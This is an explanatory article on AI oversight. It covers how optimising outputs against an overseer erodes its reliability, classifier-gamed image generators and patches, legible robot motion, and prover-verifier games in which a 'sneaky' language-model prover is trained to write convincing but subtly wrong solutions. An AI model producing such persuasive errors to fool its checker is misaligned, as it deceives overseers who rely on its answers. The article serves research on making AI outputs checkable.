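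The link between margin and truth can also break without any strange outputs. Suppose that out of 1,000 ordinary outputs, 990 are right and have an acceptance score of 0.88, and 10 are wrong and have a score of 0.999. The overseer accepts everything and is right 99% of the time. Rewarding log-odds under a drift penalty of strength 1 again multiplies each output's probability by its odds, about 7.3 for the right outputs and 999 for the wrong ones. After rescaling, about 58% of outputs are wrong, even though the overseer hasn't changed and could have seen any of these outputs before.

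Limiting how much training changes the output probabilities preserves part of the guarantee. If training makes no output more than K times as likely as before, the error rate can't grow more than K-fold. In this example K is about 58, just enough to turn a 1% error rate into 58%. Factors of this size are realistic. The model that learned to produce a target phrase reliably started at 3.5%, so training made the phrase nearly 30 times as likely.

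Researchers have studied a similar problem in *strategic classification*, where people change their features to get a favourable verdict, as a loan applicant might. In the usual set-up, which *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) follows, the training examples are independent draws, but at test time people respond to the finished classifier. If the boundary is a straight line, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, at right angles to it. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows that people can raise their scores by at most the maximum distance they can move times the length of the weight vector.

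If no solution can move more than 2 units, the example overseer's scores can rise by at most 10. Any solution scoring above 10 must then have been on the accepting side before it moved, so a wide enough margin is again as strong evidence as it was on unmoved data. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) redefines the margin to allow for such movement. In the standard case, its adjusted hinge loss first adds 2 times the length of the weights, here 10, to every score. A wrong solution that scores −2 has an ordinary hinge loss of 0 but an adjusted loss of 9, because it could move to a score of 8. To use this, a developer would have to retrain the overseer and would need a limit on how far outputs can move. It is hard to say what that limit would be, because a generator can easily rewrite a whole answer.

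Retraining the overseer creates a further problem, because the generator can adapt to the new overseer too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this loop in general, treating the data as a function of the deployed model. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a model whose predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from using them. Each round needs fresh labels for the new outputs, which the developer may not have. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives bounds on the performance of a fixed classifier after the data have changed in response to it.

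A guarantee that holds under arbitrary shifts in the examples is possible if the classifier may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that examines the unlabelled test examples alongside the training data and abstains on some of them. Even if an adversary picks the test examples, the method keeps errors low and seldom abstains on examples from the original distribution. The guarantee doesn't limit how often it abstains on unfamiliar examples, so if a generator drifted far enough, the classifier might abstain on all its outputs. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) studies a harder version in which examples arrive one at a time and the family of classifiers may not contain a perfect one.

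To abstain on the right outputs, an overseer has to consider how each output compares with the overseer's training data, which the margin doesn't measure. If the example overseer referred only its low-margin cases to a person, (300, 400) would be among the last it referred. Deep networks can be just as confident about inputs far from their training data.

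## What happened when images, objects and robot movements were optimised to be recognised?

Since the early 2010s, researchers have optimised images, physical objects and robot movements so that a classifier or a person would recognise them. All of this work changes the outputs and leaves the overseer's decision boundary fixed. The overseer usually picks from several classes, such as "tiger" or "teapot", so it assigns a probability to each class instead of giving a single acceptance score. It is confident when one class gets nearly all the probability.

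### Image generators trained with a classifier

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be real. Training teaches the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) added class labels to this setup. In its AC-GAN, the generator receives noise and a requested class, such as "goldfinch", and the discriminator also outputs a probability for each class.

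Let L_S be the average log probability that the discriminator gives to an image's true source (real or generated), and L_C the average log probability that it gives to the correct class. Training the discriminator maximises L_S + L_C, and training the generator maximises L_C − L_S. The generator therefore does best when its images look real and the classifier assigns them to the requested class.

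Odena and colleagues trained 100 of these models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ten classes per model. Inception, a separate classifier, recognised the requested class in 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. A model that memorised one photograph per class would score very well on this test, so they also measured how much the images within each class varied. They used a lenient standard, the variation in the ImageNet class whose real photographs varied least, and the generated images exceeded it in 84.7% of classes.

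The results showed no trade-off between recognisability and variety. Of the classes with little variety, 74% had a recognition rate of 1% or less, while 78% of the more varied classes had a rate above 1%. But this compares different classes, some of which are harder to draw than others, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer puts more weight on the classifier.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, worked this out. The generator's classification loss is minus the average log probability that the classifier gives to the requested class. It splits into two parts:

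loss = KL(Q ‖ C) + H(class | image).

For a given generated image, Q is the true probability that each class was the one requested, and C is the classifier's estimate of that probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between Q and C and is zero when they agree. H is the entropy of the class given the image, which is the uncertainty about the requested class that remains once the image is known. Training the generator lowers H by making the requested class easier to infer from the image. Training the classifier can't change H, because the generated images are fixed at that point.

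Overlap between real classes causes a problem. Gong and colleagues tested this with numbers instead of images, using three classes that followed bell curves with means of 0, 3 and 6 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. If the classes are equally common, a value of 4 comes from the middle class about 62% of the time and from the third class about 38%. A generator that reproduces these proportions has an average loss of about 0.66 at that value, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier. If it produces a 4 only when asked for the middle class, the loss falls to about 0.48. The loss also pushes the third class outwards, because a 6, its most typical value, belongs to it only 67% of the time, while a 12 belongs to it more than 99.9% of the time.

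The generator produces the outcomes that the classifier forecasts, so it can lower the classification loss by dropping the other 38%. Gong and colleagues proved that even when the generated data as a whole match the real data, this loss is lowest if each value appears only under the class that the classifier rates most likely. Their trained AC-GAN did this, splitting the three overlapping curves at the classifier's boundaries. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, ran a similar test without the real-or-generated part of the training, and the AC-GAN produced almost the same value every time for each class.

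The same thing happened with handwritten digits. Gong and colleagues made one group of ones and zeros and another of twos and zeros, so that half of all the digits were zeros. A zero could have come from either group. As they increased the weight on the classifier, the AC-GAN generated fewer zeros, although the zeros' only fault was being hard to classify.

Both papers propose fixes. Gong and colleagues added a twin classifier, trained only on generated images, and penalised the generator when the twin could easily identify the class. This restores the missing entropy term. Hou and colleagues made the classifier treat "real cat" and "generated cat" as different classes and rewarded the generator for images classified as real cats. An older design has no separate classifier. Its discriminator receives the label along with the image and classifies the labelled image as real or generated. *Image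 Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, dates this design to shortly after the first GANs.

### The Inception Score

Researchers also used a classifier's confidence to measure image quality. The Inception Score, introduced in 2016, is

IS = exp( average over images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where p(y|x) stands for the class probabilities that Inception gives to image x, and p(y) for their average over all the generated images. The logarithm of the score is H(y) − H(y|x). The score is therefore high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images are spread across many classes. With 1,000 classes, it runs from 1 to 1,000.

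The H(y) term penalises a generator that repeats the same recognisable picture. It does not reward variety within a class, so a generator that memorised one very clear photograph for each of the 1,000 classes would score close to 1,000. Hou and colleagues compared generators trained on small photographs in 100 classes, and their results show how much the score can miss. In the table, precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety in the real images the generator covers.

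| Method | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN | 11.66 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Twin classifiers | 12.07 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Classifier that separates real from generated | 11.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The first and last rows have almost the same Inception Score, but the AC-GAN covers about half as much of the variety in the real images. With a different GAN loss, the AC-GAN's recall was 0.08, compared with 0.70 for Hou and colleagues' method. AC-GAN training was often unstable in their experiments, so the classifier's bias towards images that are easy to classify may not explain the whole gap.

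In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) explained why the score makes a bad target. In their simplest example, the real data come from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier is the best possible one for those data. The generator with the highest score outputs minus infinity half the time and plus infinity the other half. Numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the real data, which almost never go beyond 10. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, since this one is already optimal for the real data.

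The score also depends on classifier details largely unrelated to image quality. The same 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set scored 11.5% higher with one version of Inception than with another that was almost equally accurate. CIFAR-10 has different classes from ImageNet, and Inception classified its photographs with very low confidence. The average entropy of its predictions was 4.7 bits, compared with 2.0 bits on ImageNet photographs and 6.5 bits on random pixels. A generator trained to lower that entropy could therefore end up producing images quite unlike real photographs.

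Barratt and Sharma accept that the score tracked human judgements of quality over much of its normal range, and *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) still calls it a standard metric. A score can be reasonable for comparing ordinary generators and still reward absurd outputs when someone optimises for it directly.

### Objects designed for a classifier

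An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used the same technique to make classifiers get things right. Let x be a photograph, y its true class, L the classifier's loss and δ a permitted change. An attacker looks for the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), while Salman and colleagues minimised it. They changed the objects and left the classifier alone, since the person running a classifier sometimes controls the objects too. A drone operator, for example, controls the landing pad as well as the software.

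To design a patch for tigers, their algorithm starts with random pixels. It pastes the patch onto a photograph of a tiger at a random position, angle and size. It calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's loss, adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeats this with more photographs of tigers. A patch one twentieth the size of the image raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3%. When the researchers degraded the patched images with 15 kinds of corruption not used to design the patches, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. QR codes, which are designed for machines to read, did worse in the same test.

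The patches also worked on real objects. Salman and colleagues printed them on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four objects and photographed each from 18 positions. The classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of the photographs without a patch and in 83% with one. For an eggnog container, the rate rose from 22% to 44%.

In a separate test, a simulated drone had to land using a downward-facing camera and a model that estimated the position of the landing pad. The researchers optimised the pattern on the pad to reduce the model's error. In simulated bad weather, the drone landed on this pad more reliably and more quickly than on a standard one.

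Salman and colleagues only put patches on objects of the matching class, so they did not measure the effect of putting a tiger patch on a teapot. Their algorithm never tries this either, so it has no penalty for making a teapot look like a tiger. An easy way to reduce the loss is to fill the patch with whatever the classifier associates most strongly with tigers, and that would probably make the classifier label a teapot as a tiger too. Other researchers had already used closely related methods to make adversarial patches, which are stickers that cause a classifier to misidentify the objects they are on.

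The tiger patch provides *completeness*, meaning that the overseer accepts good outputs, but not *soundness*, meaning that it rejects bad outputs, even those designed to be accepted. Research on prover-verifier games formalises both conditions. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of patched tigers but also labels 80% of patched teapots as tigers. If only tigers are given patches, every patched object it labels as a tiger is one. If anyone can print a patch, and patched tigers and teapots are equally common, 47% of the patched objects it labels as tigers are teapots. The classifier and the patch are the same in both cases, so the label's reliability depends on who controls the patches.

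The landing pad has a similar weakness. The drone's model always outputs a position, so its output can't show that no pad is in view or that someone has painted a copy of the pattern on an unsafe roof.

A designer could try to add soundness by also pasting the tiger patch onto other objects during training and penalising any "tiger" verdict. The patch would then have to bring out features that tigers already have, so it might help less with real tigers.

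### Robot movements that reveal a goal

When a robot arm reaches towards two cups standing close together, people nearby may need to know early which one it will take. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes between two properties of the arm's movement. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient path. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly, whether or not it is the right goal.

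The legibility of a path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual goal g* as the movement unfolds:

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, when a clue is most useful. Suppose an observer judges the movement at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On a straight path to the left-hand cup, the observer's probabilities for that cup might be 0.5, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, which gives a legibility of 0.60. If the arm first swings out to the left, they might be 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99, which gives 0.84. The curved path is more legible but less predictable, because an observer who already knew the goal would not expect the detour. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

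This formula can reward very strange movements because the observer model divides all its probability among the goals on a list. A wild swing to the left is an unlikely way to reach either cup, but if it is even less likely for the right-hand cup, the model assigns more probability to the left-hand one. A real person might conclude that the robot was broken. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the optimisation could depart from what an observer would expect, a limit they called a *trust region*. In studies with novice users, optimising within the region made the motion significantly more legible. Optimising the modelled observer's confidence beyond it produced motion that people found confusing, and they became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

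Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that people and robots worked together more fluently when the robot's motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. Motion planned only to complete the task could harm coordination.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to assistive robots. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which object the user wants and helps to reach it. The robot scores each possible movement for legibility by comparing how likely the movement would be if the user wanted the inferred object with how likely it would be if the user wanted the most confusable alternative. The score is the log of the ratio between these two likelihoods, much like a margin. The robot balances this score against progress towards the object.

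In a simulation with two targets close together, 20 people used the system at three settings. Halfway through each trial, the system paused for them to say which target the robot had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Identified the inferred target | Intuitiveness (out of 10) | Collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

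Guessing would give 50%, so people learned very little from the ordinary motion. Most of the benefit came from the moderate setting. Some participants found the highest setting overly assertive, and ratings of collaboration did not improve further. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible motion reduced their effort on the joystick by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

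The robot's motion shows what the system has inferred the user wants, and that inference may be wrong. Clear motion could help the user notice the mistake sooner, but the system also takes more control as its confidence rises, so a confident mistake could be harder to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to oversight, because participants had to decide whether a robot was about to make a mistake. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put a shape into the hole of the matching colour, and they could push the arm to correct it. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% for the rest. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

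The robot's competence significantly affected how accurately people predicted failures, but legibility did not. People missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one. When the robot would have succeeded on its own, they corrected the poor robot 2.0% of the time and the good one 9.8% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

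Each combination of competence and motion had only ten participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. Participants also tended to step in late. When the motion was legible, they did so with an average of 16% of the path left for the good robot and 4% for the poor one. By then, the goal may have been obvious whatever the style of motion. Half of the planned failures were near misses around the correct hole, where knowing which hole the robot is heading for doesn't help much.

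More recent methods let designers adjust how legible a movement is. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (efficient) to 1 (as legible as possible). They point out that ambiguous movement could be useful for hiding a robot's goal from an adversary.

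*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a robot uses legible motion only when another possible target lies in a zone where an efficient path would be confusing. Otherwise the robot takes the efficient path, which avoids distorting a movement whose goal is already clear. Both groups tested their methods in simulation and scored legibility by formula, so it isn't yet clear how well people would read the resulting movements.

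### Known classes and limited changes

Optimising for recognition worked best when the designer knew the true class and kept the output close to normal. The patches went on the right objects and covered a small part of the image, and legible motion helped people as long as it stayed within the trust region. The Inception Score doesn't check whether the class is correct or compare the images with real ones, and in Barratt and Sharma's example the generator with the best possible score outputs infinities.

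The AC-GAN still avoided cases where classes overlap, even though its designer chooses the class and its discriminator pushes the images towards realism. An inspector looking at one image at a time could miss this, because each image might be realistic and correctly labelled. The omission shows only across the whole set. Similarly, a language model trained to write easily classified answers could stop producing answers that are correct but hard to judge, without any single answer looking wrong.

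These older systems also have an advantage over most language models because the generator can make the classification true. An image generator asked for a goldfinch can draw one, and a robot that signals the left-hand cup can then pick it up. But if a language model has wrongly worked out that Shawna's father is 36, presenting the answer differently won't make it correct.

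## How do prover-verifier games train solutions that are easy to check?

With true labels, a developer can penalise persuasive mistakes only when they appear in training, and an overseer trained on few such mistakes may not recognise them. In a prover-verifier game, the generator, called the *prover*, deliberately produces these mistakes. It writes some solutions that are meant to be right and others that are meant to look right but be wrong, and the developer repeatedly retrains the overseer, called the *verifier*, on both.

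The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but honest verifier of a claim. Suppose the claim is that 8,051 is not prime. Finding its factors takes some work, but if the prover sends "83 and 97", the verifier only has to multiply them. This check is complete, because a convincing message exists for every number that isn't prime. It is also sound, because no message can convince a verifier that multiplies that a prime such as 8,053 isn't prime.

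People designed that check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues asked whether two neural networks could find such checks by playing against each other.

### Why the verifier should commit first

In the game, the verifier receives a yes-or-no problem and a message from the prover, and outputs the probability v that the answer is yes. Its loss is −log v if the true answer is yes and −log(1 − v) if it is no. The prover's loss is −log v either way. The two losses are therefore identical when the answer is yes, but when it is no, lowering one raises the other.

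Whether a reliable check emerges depends on the order of play. Each player chooses a strategy, which is a complete rule for what to do with any input, and the problem arrives before, between or after these choices. At an *equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy. If one player commits first and allows for the other's best response, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues worked through all eight orders:

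| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy (four orders) | It can adopt "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever suits that problem, and learns no check |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the problem arrives | The prover does best by sending messages that carry no information |
| Both commit at once, then the problem arrives | A complete and sound check is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
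| The verifier commits before the problem arrives and before the prover commits (two orders) | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound checks |

A prover that moves first benefits from being vague because the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover's messages reveal. Suppose true and false claims are equally common. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier outputs 0.5 and the prover's loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the messages let the verifier output 0.9 for true claims and 0.1 for false ones, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20.

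When the verifier moves first, it commits to a rule, and the prover then exploits any gap in that rule. If the rule isn't complete and sound, the verifier can do better by switching to one that is, because the prover's best response is then to send genuine proofs. This argument assumes that such a rule is available to the verifier.

Anil and colleagues tested the game on two small tasks. In one, the prover sees a single bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It can't send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can send the other 14 whatever the bit is, so they prove nothing. The verifier receives only the token, and it learned to accept only "1". In the other task, the verifier has to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares, but can look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When the plus was the wrong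 colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence that these checks were sound, because a verifier can also do well by learning some habit of its own prover. So the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all of the cases it should have. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, accepted every one of these cases, so cooperative training gave completeness without soundness, as with the tiger patch.

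### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game so that the verifier grades written solutions instead of answering the problem itself. A single large language model plays either of two provers, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover earns rewards for convincing correct solutions, and the *sneaky* prover for convincing incorrect ones. The sneaky prover's prompt introduces a "dishonest mode" and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

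In this setting, the two conditions become:

- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is right and the verifier gives it v = 1.
- *Soundness*: on every problem, the verifier gives v = 0 to any wrong solution from any prover in the same family of models.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, the game is at an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. A solution is *suitable* if it fits its prover's role, so the helpful prover's solution must be right and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The proof requires the provers' reward to rank every suitable solution above every unsuitable one and, among suitable solutions, to rise with v. It also requires the verifier's loss to be zero only when v matches the truth.

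Suppose both conditions hold. The helpful prover's solutions are already correct and fully accepted, so it can't do better. The sneaky prover gets v = 0 for every wrong solution and would earn even less for a right one. The verifier makes no mistakes. No player has a reason to change strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose instead that the game is at an equilibrium. The verifier could judge perfectly, so its loss must already be zero. If the helpful prover submitted a wrong solution, it would gain by switching to a correct one. If it submitted a correct solution but the verifier gave it less than the top score, the verifier's loss would be above zero. Neither can happen, so completeness holds. For soundness, suppose some wrong solution scored above zero. The sneaky prover is submitting either a correct solution, which is unsuitable for its role, or a wrong one that scores zero.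 Either way, it would gain by switching to the higher-scoring wrong solution, so every wrong solution must score zero.

Language models break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows a prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, but a language model samples its text at random and can represent only some mappings. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for an approximate, local one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the corresponding theorem for the 2021 game also depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. When those restrictions are relaxed, being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

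The proof also assumes the verifier can judge perfectly, which a small model can't do. A perfect verifier accepts every correct solution, however hard it is to follow, so the theorem gives no reason to expect clear solutions. If the game does produce them, that is because the real verifier is too weak to follow unclear ones.

### What happens in each round

The researchers divided the training problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round then had three steps:

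1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.
2. Train a fresh copy of the small model on these solutions. This is the round's verifier.
3. Train a fresh copy of the large model by reinforcement learning, alternating at random between the helpful and sneaky prompts, with the verifier's score as part of the reward.

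Only the solutions carry over from one round to the next. If a trick fools the verifier in round 2, the verifier trains on examples of it from round 3 onwards, so the sneaky prover has to find a new trick.

The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. Its score V can be any number, and for a right and a wrong solution its loss is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

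plus a small penalty on V². If the right solution scores 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores would leave this part of the loss unchanged, so the penalty on V² is there to keep scores centred on zero. The loss teaches the verifier which of two solutions is more likely to be right, without teaching it how likely either one is. In early tests, an ordinary loss on single solutions led to much the same training dynamics.

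### Two rewards for the prover

The *signed relative convincingness* (SRC) reward worked best. It compares each solution's score with the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it is suitable and loses the difference if it is unsuitable. A solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is right.

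The alternative was *correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC), in which a suitable solution earns its score V and an unsuitable one gets −2. The table applies both rewards to an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1.2. In training, each role has its own batches, but the table uses one batch to make the rewards easier to compare.

| Solution | V | V minus average | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
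|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 | −2 |
| Wrong, convincing | 2.0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.2 |

Under SRC, a helpful prover is penalized less for a convincing wrong solution (−0.8) than for an unconvincing right one (−1). Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the theorem's ranking rule here to prioritize being convincing over being right.

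Like the signed margin, SRC encourages a helpful prover that is probably right to be as convincing as possible. But if the prover is probably wrong, SRC pushes its score down only towards the average, because it heavily penalizes any score below that. For example, if the answer has a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.02 for a score 0.1 above the average, −0.16 for a score 0.8 above it, and −1 for any score below it.

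CGC fits the theorem better but worked less well. If the verifier is becoming harder to fool, the sneaky prover should need more training steps to succeed with each new round. Under CGC, the number of steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't start rising until round 5. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier learn to recognize which prover had written a solution instead of whether it was right. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell the provers apart. Under SRC, the model was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. Under CGC, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout. This supports the explanation, although the researchers say they may not have found the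 best settings for CGC.

### How hard the verifier became to fool

With the SRC reward, the sneaky prover took longer each round to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. But the two provers share weights, so training one could have hindered the other. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues attacked each verifier with separate models trained only to be sneaky. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the attacks on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks were far from exhaustive.

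The errors that still got through became subtler. In the initial round, one wrong solution to a problem about exam times added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. The paint solution from round 3 had only one error, in a division. GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions, and its average marks rose over the rounds, but each solution's worst portion still scored very low. Not every late error was subtle, since another round 3 solution that scored well with the verifier treated November as having 11 days.

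The method worked only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover ended up weak and hard to read. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts", then started counting in dollars and answered 385. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

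Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The result at equal size may also occur because a strong verifier can follow convoluted solutions, so the prover has little need to write clearly. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one verifier size, so poor settings may also explain some of the failures.

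*Trust but Verify* (2026) reports a similar lower limit in tests that involved no training. One language model questioned another about its answer and then accepted or rejected it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verdicts were close to chance because the verifier had too little knowledge of the subjects. A developer who wants to use these games on harder problems therefore needs a verifier with enough knowledge to check the solutions, which may mean a larger model.

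### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people with little time to check its solutions judged them about as accurately as they judged the starting model's. But it solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained on correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. OpenAI says the helpful prover improved half as much as the prover trained on correctness alone, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

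This figure may overstate how much accuracy the prover loses when trained for legibility. Training only for correctness makes solutions progressively less legible, so stopping it earlier would have given a less accurate prover whose solutions were easier to read. Kirchner and colleagues considered this, but knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. Their game also requires the prover to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest that doing these in separate texts might reduce or remove the loss of accuracy.

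In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that keeping a model's language close to human language unavoidably limits its accuracy. They define *language drift* as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ π), where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers to a problem and π is the model's. They prove that training on correct answers alone allows unlimited drift, while imitating a fixed set of examples keeps it bounded. They also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser one would allow a higher maximum accuracy.

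The first result is consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only prover, which became unintelligible while still getting answers right. The second result is weaker than it looks, because its measure of drift includes the answers. If people get a problem right 90% of the time, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 0.37, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of at least 1.06, even if both write perfectly clear prose. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift could lie entirely in the answers. They argue that this still counts, because a model that follows faulty human reasoning with a right answer has changed what the reasoning means. But a model that gives clear and correct reasoning more often than people do also drifts under this definition. So the theorem doesn't show that clarity reduces accuracy, or how large any loss would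 be in practice.

Existing models give mixed evidence on whether making reasoning easier to follow reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that penalising its reasoning model R1-Zero for mixing English and Chinese made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models and found that the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped weaker models reach the answer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, ranked first, which suggests that a model can be both accurate and easy to follow, at least by this measure.

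### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee put the suggestion of using two texts into practice with what they call a *decoupled* game, in which one model, the *solver*, solves the problem and another, the *translator*, rewrites the solution. They train the solver only for correctness and freeze it before training the translator. A sneaky translator is told the true answer and writes a convincing solution that gives a different answer.

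Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover complete only if it solves every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept a solution when it is right, so a model can be checkable and still make mistakes. They prove a corresponding theorem that, when the verifier leads, the equilibria are the cases in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

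They used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy, as one would expect of a model trained to copy the answer. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain. The ordinary prover in this experiment lost 35 of its 57 points of accuracy, while Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost about 20 of 80. Kim and Lee's version used different models, prompts, training algorithms and verifier loss. Their ordinary game stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, whereas the decoupled game ran for eight rounds. Kim and Lee also suggest that the ordinary prover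 may have lost accuracy because it had to write its proof without any rough working first. Letting it think before writing might recover much of that accuracy without a separate solver, but they did not test this.

### What the translator earns for a wrong answer

The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator is supposed to keep its answer. In these cases, the translator's reward is important for oversight. For each solution, the translator writes four versions. Kim and Lee convert the verifier's scores to log-odds and rescale them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that changes the solver's answer earns −2, and so does one with a score of 0 or below. A version with a positive score s earns s if the solver was right and −s if it was wrong. For four evenly spaced scores, this gives:

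| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
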